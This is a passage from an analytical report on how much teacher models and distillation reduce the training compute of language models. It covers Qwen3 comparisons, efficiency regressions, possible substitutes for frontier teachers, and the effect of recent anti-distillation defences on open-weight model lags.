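| With Qwen3-32B as its teacher | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.0× |

Alibaba released both teachers as products and used them to train several students, so counting all of a teacher's training toward one small model overstates that model's cost. Still, a developer who has to build the teacher first loses nearly all of the saving.

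This doesn't mean that distillation produced the 11× saving, because the small model had almost matched the large one before any distillation in post-training. In Alibaba's published scores for the base models, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 69.5 across 15 benchmarks and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 70.2.

Much of that progress came from its mixture-of-experts design. Alibaba reports that such models perform about as well as ordinary Qwen3 models trained on the same data, while using a fifth of the active parameters. That accounts for about 5× of the 11×, or two-thirds on a log scale, and leaves about 2.2× for better data and training methods. The data and methods probably improved by more than that, because Alibaba heavily overtrained the small model, using about 12,000 tokens per active parameter.

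The remaining 2.2× also depends partly on teachers. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions, instructions and code for pretraining, and to clean up text extracted from PDFs. The earlier generation that serves as the benchmark therefore also supplied training data. Alibaba doesn't give the size of the models that wrote the text. If it used the 72-billion-parameter version, writing each trillion tokens took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. That is nearly a fifth of the small model's total training compute, though all the Qwen3 models shared the data.

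Sorting models into distilled and non-distilled would hide much of this reliance on teacher models. An analyst who looked only at post-training would exclude Qwen3-30B-A3B and keep the flagship, but both were trained on the same synthetic text. The flagship's reasoning training also began with answers generated by QwQ-32B. The named teachers were all Alibaba's own models, so Alibaba would still have had them without access to other companies' models.

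The comparison also illustrates the dispute about running costs. Qwen3-30B-A3B was 11 times cheaper to train than Qwen2.5-72B, but it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. At the prices Scher considered most realistic, running the newer model on the index cost about $38, about 11 times the $3.40 for the older one.

### A forecast with a moving target

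DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 65.9 on the index. Scher used his estimate to predict the least training compute that any model would need to score 65 a year later, and Shah made a competing prediction.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (operations) | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
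| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× |

The date has passed, but the forecast can't be scored as written because Artificial Analysis has changed the index several times. The company gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 52 in *Recent open weights model launches*, published in April 2026. The same model scores 45 on version 4.1.1 in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B* and 31 on version 4.3 in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 vs Qwen3.5 9B*. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of language models, now uses version 5.0.

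A fair replacement would keep the capability fixed rather than the numerical score. An analyst could run DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current version of the index and use its new score as the target. The analyst could also use Epoch AI's capability index, where Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists the model's score as 144. Either way, the analyst would need the training compute of every small model that might qualify.

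One candidate is Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) gives it a score of 37, two points below GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting. The article doesn't give its training compute. If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen3, training took about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. That would be within both forecasters' intervals but above both central forecasts, provided the model matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

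Scoring the forecast would test the overall rate, but not the role of teachers. Both forecasters allowed distilled models to count.

### Teachers among the advantages of individual developers

Another way to look for teachers is to ask whether some developers consistently get more from their compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted

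$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{score}) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10}(\text{compute}) + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{remainder}$$

The period term measures progress shared by all developers, the developer term measures one company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is whatever is specific to a single model. Each term x corresponds to a compute multiplier of 10^(x/β_c), where β_c is 0.789.

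Shared progress raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods. Microsoft used compute 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied within companies, with a model at the 90th percentile 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th after accounting for release date and developer.

Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage, along with good datasets, fine-tuning methods and engineering. Microsoft's 60.5× advantage is consistent with a benefit from teachers, since Microsoft distilled its Phi models from OpenAI's. But that figure compares Microsoft with small developers, who may be inefficient for many other reasons. Its advantage over Alibaba's Qwen team is about 9×. Microsoft may also have chosen training text that suited this kind of test.

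A teacher's contribution could appear in any of the three terms:

- If one company regularly uses better teachers than its rivals, the benefit goes into the developer term.
- If most developers start using the same public teacher outputs at about the same time, it counts as shared progress.
- If a company distils only some of its models, much of the benefit goes into the remainder.

The developer term is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what teachers contribute. The remainder is especially hard to interpret because 770 of the models come from 211 base models. Many are fine-tuned versions of somebody else's model, and the researchers often recorded the base model's token count for them. Any gain from fine-tuning on a teacher's answers would then look like unexplained efficiency.

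The study's own example of falling compute requirements ends with a distilled model. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The study attributes roughly 10× to Nvidia's advantage over Google and 7.5× to shared progress. But Nvidia made Minitron by removing parts of a larger trained model and training what was left to imitate the original. Minitron's compute figure, 10^21.4 operations, covers only about 100 billion training tokens, so it appears to leave out the larger model's training and therefore to overstate Nvidia's efficiency.

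Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier to compute. Below the frontier, efficiency matters much more, so teachers could contribute more there. But the study leaves out reasoning models, including students that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning traces.

### What tests of a model's lineage could add

Better labels of which models were distilled would improve all of these studies. A lineage test looks for signs of a particular teacher in a finished model, such as shared phrasing, similar token probabilities or a hidden statistical pattern that the teacher's developer put into the teacher's answers. A positive result could reveal a distilled model whose developer never disclosed the teacher.

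An analyst could then add a term for students to the regression and let it vary by year. If the term grew, teachers would be speeding up the decline. The tests could be imperfect as long as their error rates were known. For example, if 90% of the models that tested positive were students and 20% of the others were too, a measured multiplier of 3× would imply a true multiplier of 3^(1/0.7), or 4.8×.

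Those error rates are hard to measure because few developers publish a complete list of their teachers. A positive result also doesn't show how the teacher's text got into the training data. DeepSeek-V3 could resemble OpenAI's models because its web crawl contained their answers, without any deliberate distillation. Two models might resemble each other because both learned from the same third model or the same public dataset.

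A negative result is even weaker evidence. A teacher that only scored web pages leaves none of its own phrasing in the data, and later reinforcement learning may change a student's style. Tests also need samples from the actual teacher, which may be an internal model its developer never released.

Even a perfect test would show only that a model had a certain teacher, not how much compute the teacher saved. Developers who distil may also have better data or engineers than those who don't.

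## What would happen if frontier models could no longer be used as teachers?

A developer who loses a frontier teacher would switch to the next-best source of training material, so the loss depends on how good that source is. Suppose a frontier model has a teacher multiplier of 5× and an older open-weight model has one of 4×. A developer who has to switch needs 1.25 times as much compute as before, not five times as much:

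$$\text{loss from a cut-off} = \frac{M_{\text{frontier teacher}}}{M_{\text{best substitute}}}$$

The possible substitutes are older models, a developer's own specialist models, paid human experts and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They are much better at replacing a frontier teacher for skills that many models already have than for skills that only the newest models have.

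### Is the strongest model the best teacher?

In public attempts to teach models to reason, the strongest model has often not been the best teacher. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, writes in *How distillation is used today* that the developers of OpenThoughts and the Olmo models have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to stronger teachers. He adds that a smaller, unexpected model often teaches better.

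The best open collection of reasoning traces still comes from QwQ-32B, which Lambert calls ancient in *Open models recap*, a podcast episode with Brand. Many people, including Lambert, have tried to improve on the collection by gathering new answers from a much stronger open-weight model such as Z.AI's GLM-5.2. None has succeeded, and the reason is unknown. Lambert suspects that the students' earlier training had already made them too similar to Alibaba's Qwen models, so a developer would have to redo the middle stage of training before another teacher could help. That would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that students learned more from teachers whose likely next tokens overlapped with their own.

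These failures don't show that a stronger teacher is useless. Most are unpublished, and researchers have spent much longer tuning their recipes around QwQ-32B than around its possible replacements. Florian Brand, of the AI company Prime Intellect, describes the missing experiment, in which a developer would keep the rest of the training the same and compare 10 million tokens from the latest Claude model with 10 million from an open-weight model two generations older. Brand doesn't expect anyone to publish this, because they would have to reveal how they had extracted Claude's reasoning.

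In Lu and Liu's small pretraining experiments, a teacher no stronger than the student improved perplexity about a quarter as much as the best teachers did. The rest of the improvement required a stronger teacher, but none of the teachers had more than 8 billion parameters, so a developer without access to a frontier model could easily replace them.

Developers' behaviour suggests that they value the newest teachers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, repeats a report that the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. MiniMax would have had little reason to hurry if it thought the previous version taught just as well, though switching may also have taken almost no effort.

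The strongest models are hardest to replace as teachers in a new domain. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A developer entering this field could collect some problems, have a frontier model solve them, and use the solutions for a first round of fine-tuning. An older model that can't solve the problems couldn't supply this training data. For such a skill, the best substitute might have a multiplier close to 1×, so the developer would lose nearly all the benefit of the frontier teacher.

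The effect therefore depends on how long the cut-off lasts. If companies withheld each new model for a year, the same teachers would arrive a year late, and developers working on older capabilities might barely be affected. If the companies never again let others train on their models' outputs, the loss would start small, because developers would keep the open-weight models and datasets they had already downloaded, but it would grow as the available teachers fell further behind the frontier.

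Some substitutes also depend on frontier models. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, points out in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that the American company Thinking Machines used Chinese models to get its reinforcement learning started. He argues that American developers who obey the frontier companies' terms of service end up learning from those companies' models indirectly, through Chinese ones. If that is right, an experiment with today's open-weight teachers overstates how well developers could manage after a long cut-off, because the next generation of those teachers would also be weaker than it would have been with access to frontier models.

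### Experts, specialists and practice

Developers can get worked solutions in a new domain from human experts instead of a stronger model. Beren Millidge argues that American companies already "distil" from people by paying specialists in mathematics, science, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of people who could do the same work. Millidge suspects that Chinese developers prefer to learn from models because it is much cheaper and easier than managing people, and says that his own company, Zyphra, does so too.

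Answers written by experts can cost much more than answers written by a model. Lambert puts typical fine-tuning sets at about a million prompts with high-quality answers. If an expert earns $50 an hour and needs an hour for each answer, a million answers cost $50 million. If a model writes 10,000 tokens for each answer at $30 per million tokens, the price that Stratechery gives for OpenAI's Sol, they cost $300,000. The hour and the token count are invented, and an expert would probably need longer to write out such detailed reasoning. The student's training compute doesn't include either expense, so losing frontier teachers could make a capability much more expensive in dollars without changing its measured training compute.

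But a developer may not need to replace all million answers. According to Millidge, a teacher's examples mainly help the model succeed often enough at first for RLVR to begin, and RLVR produces the large gains. If 10,000 expert answers were enough for that, they would cost $500,000 on the same assumptions. The cost of losing a teacher therefore depends heavily on how much of its material can be replaced by reinforcement learning.

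A market for such data seems to be growing in China. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese developers in April 2026, they were surprised by how little outside data the developers seemed to use, although Brand doubts the developers told them everything. By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing about new companies selling data and developers wanting to buy it. Brand suggests developers behind the frontier might buy the same data later at a discount.

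Developers can also use their own specialist models as teachers. DeepSeek and Microsoft both combined specialists in this way, and Liu and colleagues found that the method saved compute even though every teacher came from the same base model. Z.AI used a related method for GLM-5, which Lambert summarises as fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent tasks and general skills in turn, with distillation across the stages. Moonshot's published recipe for Kimi K2.5 doesn't include distillation from several teachers, so this step is helpful but apparently not essential.

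A specialist can't fully replace a frontier teacher, because its own skills first have to come from reinforcement learning, human data or another teacher.

R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning without being deliberately trained on another model's reasoning traces. Millidge considers getting the initial reasoning examples a minor problem compared with the others developers face in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers need varied tasks that a model can't pass by cheating, checkers that rarely make mistakes, and a way to handle attempts generated by a slightly out-of-date version of the model. A teacher's traces solve none of these problems, so developers have to learn to solve them even with access to a frontier model.

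This argument is most convincing for large companies. In DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning gave worse results than copying R1's traces. A company with its own large model can train it by reinforcement learning and then use it to teach a small one. A developer who can afford only small models depends on someone else to train the large model and share the result. After a cut-off, the price of small models might therefore depend on whether large developers kept releasing open weights.

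### Does reinforcement learning make teachers more or less valuable?

Thompson and Lambert agree that reinforcement learning has become more important, but draw opposite conclusions about teachers. Thompson says distillation gives Chinese developers a big advantage that has grown with reinforcement learning. Building training environments from scratch is expensive, and he argues a developer can avoid much of that work by using a frontier model as a teacher. He doesn't estimate the saving.

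Lambert replies that distillation mostly happens earlier, during fine-tuning and the middle stage of training. A developer could once get close to the frontier by fine-tuning on perhaps a million of a stronger model's attempts at agent tasks. After that, a developer now also has to generate and filter more data and then run large-scale reinforcement learning, so Lambert expects the teacher's share of the final performance to keep shrinking.

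Lambert also doubts that developers can afford to use a frontier model as a grader during reinforcement learning. He recalls a figure of 20 to 40 million attempts for Thinking Machines' final training run, and says that having a model such as Claude Fable grade that many would be "insanely expensive". We can check this with a rough calculation. Suppose the grader reads 20,000 tokens and writes 500 for each attempt, at Sol's prices of $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written:

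$$0.02 \times \$5 + 0.0005 \times \$30 \approx \$0.115 \text{ per attempt}$$

Grading 20 to 40 million attempts would cost between $2.3 million and $4.6 million. If the attempts were ten times as long, grading them would cost about $20 million to $41 million. That would be too much for many small developers, but perhaps not for a company like Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A stronger objection, which Lambert and Brand point out, is that frontier models are slow and training would have to wait for their grades. Developers might also do just as well with a suitable grader running on their own chips.

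A developer could avoid most of the expense by having the frontier model grade a small sample and training a cheaper grader on those grades. Lambert thinks DeepSeek may have used its small number of requests to Claude for something similar, or for a small experiment. If so, the amount of text collected from a teacher is a poor measure of the teacher's value.

An internal OpenAI study bears on whether reinforcement learning makes the teacher's contribution unimportant. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that some models in the study learned from exact reasoning traces and others from summaries of the reasoning. The models trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, and they kept their advantage after further reinforcement learning when the researchers let them use more compute to answer.

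This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't quickly erase differences in the starting material. But both groups learned from a teacher, so the study doesn't measure what a developer would lose without one. The article gives no figure for the size of the advantage or the amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also used the result to explain why it protects its models' reasoning.

The disagreement is partly about whether to measure the teacher's contribution against a model's total capability or against its lead over other models. Thompson quotes Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who accept that distillation may explain only a small part of a Chinese model's total capability. They argue that it still explains a meaningful part of the model's lead over American open-weight models, because it shortens the expensive last step from a strong base model to a nearly frontier one. They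 could be right about that step even if Lambert is right that the teacher's share of total capability is shrinking.

Lambert and Brand argue against giving teachers most of the credit. Anyone can collect answers from GLM or Kimi models, so if distillation were enough, many developers would easily have caught up with those models, but they haven't. This shows that a good teacher isn't sufficient, but not how much more the successful developers would have had to spend without one.

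### Comparing the numerical estimates

Very few of these writers offer a number. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Lambert says samples from a frontier model could gain a developer "a few months" in a specific domain. Millidge and Thompson give no estimate.

Epoch AI bases its guess on OpenAI's mini models, Olmo 3 and the models distilled from R1. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Because its recipe included other improvements besides distillation, Epoch AI treats 6× as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. The limit holds only if the models Olmo 3 beat had no teachers, which is doubtful for open models of that size. If they also learned from teachers, the comparison measures Olmo 3's advantage over other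 distilled models, and distillation could reduce training tokens by more than 6× compared with using no teacher.

Lambert's estimate comes from experience rather than a calculation, and it measures time instead of compute. The two can be compared by asking how long a developer would take to make up for a lost teacher:

$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g + \ln c}$$

Here *M* is the multiplier lost, *g* is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, and *c* is the yearly growth in the developer's own training compute. In the table, *g* is 5.9, Ho and colleagues' estimate excluding distilled models.

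| Multiplier lost | Delay if the developer's compute stays the same | Delay if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 3× | 7.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 5× | 10.9 months | 6.7 months |
| 10× | 15.6 months | 9.6 months |

For a developer whose compute is growing quickly, a few months equals a multiplier of about 2× or 3×. That is at the low end of "several-fold", so Lambert and Epoch AI may disagree less than they seem to. But Lambert was describing one domain, while Epoch AI was describing a broad set of skills, and the value of *g* is very uncertain. If progress without teachers were slower, every delay in the table would be longer.

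These delays are the time one developer would need to catch up with where it would have been. If teachers also make costs fall faster every year, a permanent cut-off would keep adding to the delay.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

If frontier teachers matter, developers who lose access to them should fall further behind. The usual measure is the time between the release of a frontier company's model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high.

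| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

These flagship models were between two and six months behind. The lag grows until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December 2026, 29 days after its release. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, gives somewhat longer lags of four to six months for Chinese open-weight models and usually eight or nine months for American ones.

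Part of the difference comes from how people measure the gap. Brand complains that after each release, people choose whichever benchmarks support their view of it. The lag also changes in jumps, because the frontier moves only when a company releases a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo scored 323, and those 14 points put Kimi K3.1 Pro 84 days closer to the frontier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

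A short lag doesn't show that a developer had a frontier teacher. Llama 3.1 405B had one of the shortest lags in the table, and Ho and colleagues knew of no distillation in its model family. Meta trained it with an unusually large amount of compute. DeepSeek-R1 took nearly twice as long to match its target, although DeepSeek's researchers have acknowledged that its base model's training data included answers written by OpenAI's models.

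Differences in compute between companies give only a rough indication of how much other advantages contribute. Epoch AI says Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. On the assumptions in the delay table, a developer with a tenth of the compute and no other advantage would be 9.6 months behind, even if its compute tripled every year. A three-month lag would account for only a factor of 2 of the tenfold gap, so something else would have to explain the remaining factor of about 5.

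Teachers could account for that 5×, but so could other factors. Companies spend much of their compute on experiments and on serving customers, and the gap in compute for training runs may be smaller than the gap in total spending. Developers who follow the frontier can copy published methods and avoid some failed experiments. Lambert and Brand also believe that Chinese developers have gained a lot of computing power from smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and domestic production.

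Comparing Chinese and American open-weight models seems more direct, since Thompson says American developers have to follow the frontier companies' terms of service. On Raschka's measure, the best Chinese model was about three months ahead of the best American one in December 2026. If teachers explained that whole lead, the formula above would imply a multiplier of 1.5–1.9×. But American developers can still benefit from frontier teachers indirectly, by learning from Chinese models. They may also have weaker teams. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who considers Moonshot's staff about as skilled as those at the leading American companies, while the best American researchers mostly work on closed models.

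Comparing how much each developer copied doesn't resolve this either. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. The number of exchanges alone therefore probably doesn't determine a developer's success. But the counts cover one company's models over different periods, and a developer that is further behind may have more reason to copy.

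### Changes in access as natural experiments

A sudden change in access could provide better evidence. An analyst would compare developers who relied on the restricted models with developers who didn't, before and after the change:

$$\text{effect} = (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})_{\text{dependent}} - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})_{\text{independent}}$$

*L* is the lag behind the frontier. If the dependent developers' average lag grew from 95 to 150 days while the independent developers' grew from 175 to 190, the estimated effect of losing access would be 55 − 15 = 40 days. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that increased both groups' lag equally, such as a sudden improvement at the frontier.

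Several changes since 2024 could serve as the starting point.

| Change in access | When | Reported effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI released o1 without showing its full reasoning | September 2024 | None published |
| Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills | April 2026 | None published |
| Anthropic introduced new defences for Claude's reasoning | The months before 12 October 2026 | 90–99% less data collected |
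| OpenAI strengthened the defences in GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time instead of 54%, or 0.9% instead of 22.9% |

Events after o1's release suggest that hiding a model's reasoning does not hold competitors back for long. OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1, its best model at the time, but according to Epoch AI, several developers produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. On SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's capability index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to a low of 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 shortly after o1. The gap grew to about 9 points by November 2025.

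Still, the episode can't isolate the effect of hiding the traces, because no earlier reasoning model had shown its traces and there is no earlier period to compare against. Developers also learned from o1's release that the goal was reachable, which may have helped them more than the missing traces hurt them. SCSP cautions that benchmark data can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

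Claude Mythos provides a different kind of test because most developers couldn't use it. In October 2026, Lambert judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had reached the same level in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month by then, so the lag was less than six months, similar to the lags for models that anyone could buy. Developers may not need access to the first model with a skill to match that skill quickly. But this is a single case, and Lambert says he is not a cybersecurity expert. Z.AI could also have learned from other strong models then on sale.

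The defences introduced in late 2026 come closer to the ideal experiment because they changed access to models that developers were already using. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presents the 90–99% reduction as early evidence. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the number of reasoning tokens extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, covers similar measures. The lower success rates it reports come from automated attacks that OpenAI ran on its own models, so they don't directly show how much less data outsiders obtained.

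Even a 99% cut in the text developers collect from frontier models may leave enough to teach a student model. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion and a 99% cut 1 billion, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. If developers had been collecting far more text than they needed, their models might get only slightly worse after a cut. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that frontier teachers don't matter, when the developers still had enough text from them.

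The effect of Anthropic's defences is also hard to date, because Anthropic introduced them over several months and a developer can keep using text it has already collected. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and it had the shortest lag in Raschka's list. But Moonshot had probably collected much of its training data before the defences took full effect. Lambert similarly thinks Claude Fable 5 arrived too late to have been an important teacher for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

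The effect of losing a teacher is hard to isolate because other changes happened at about the same time. Some Chinese developers were starting to buy more data from outside suppliers, which could hide the effect. In November 2026, the US government also moved to limit Chinese developers' remote access to advanced chips, which could exaggerate it. The delay to Z.AI's next flagship model came during a period of tighter limits on both chips and distillation, so it is hard to attribute to either one.

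Finding a comparison group is harder still. Chinese developers without frontier teachers would be ideal, since chip restrictions would affect them too, but nobody has identified such a group. American open-weight developers face different chip rules, and if they learn from Chinese models, a cut-off that weakens those models would eventually weaken the American models too. Both groups' lags would then grow, and subtracting one from the other would remove part of the effect the analyst wanted to measure.

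Comparing the same developers' progress on different skills would avoid some of these problems. If Lambert is right that teachers mainly help a model enter new domains, a cut-off should lengthen the lag on benchmarks like CritPt and have little effect on ordinary mathematics and coding. If Thompson is right that teachers replace expensive training environments, the lag should grow most on long agent tasks, including familiar ones. A shortage of chips would probably slow progress on all these skills.
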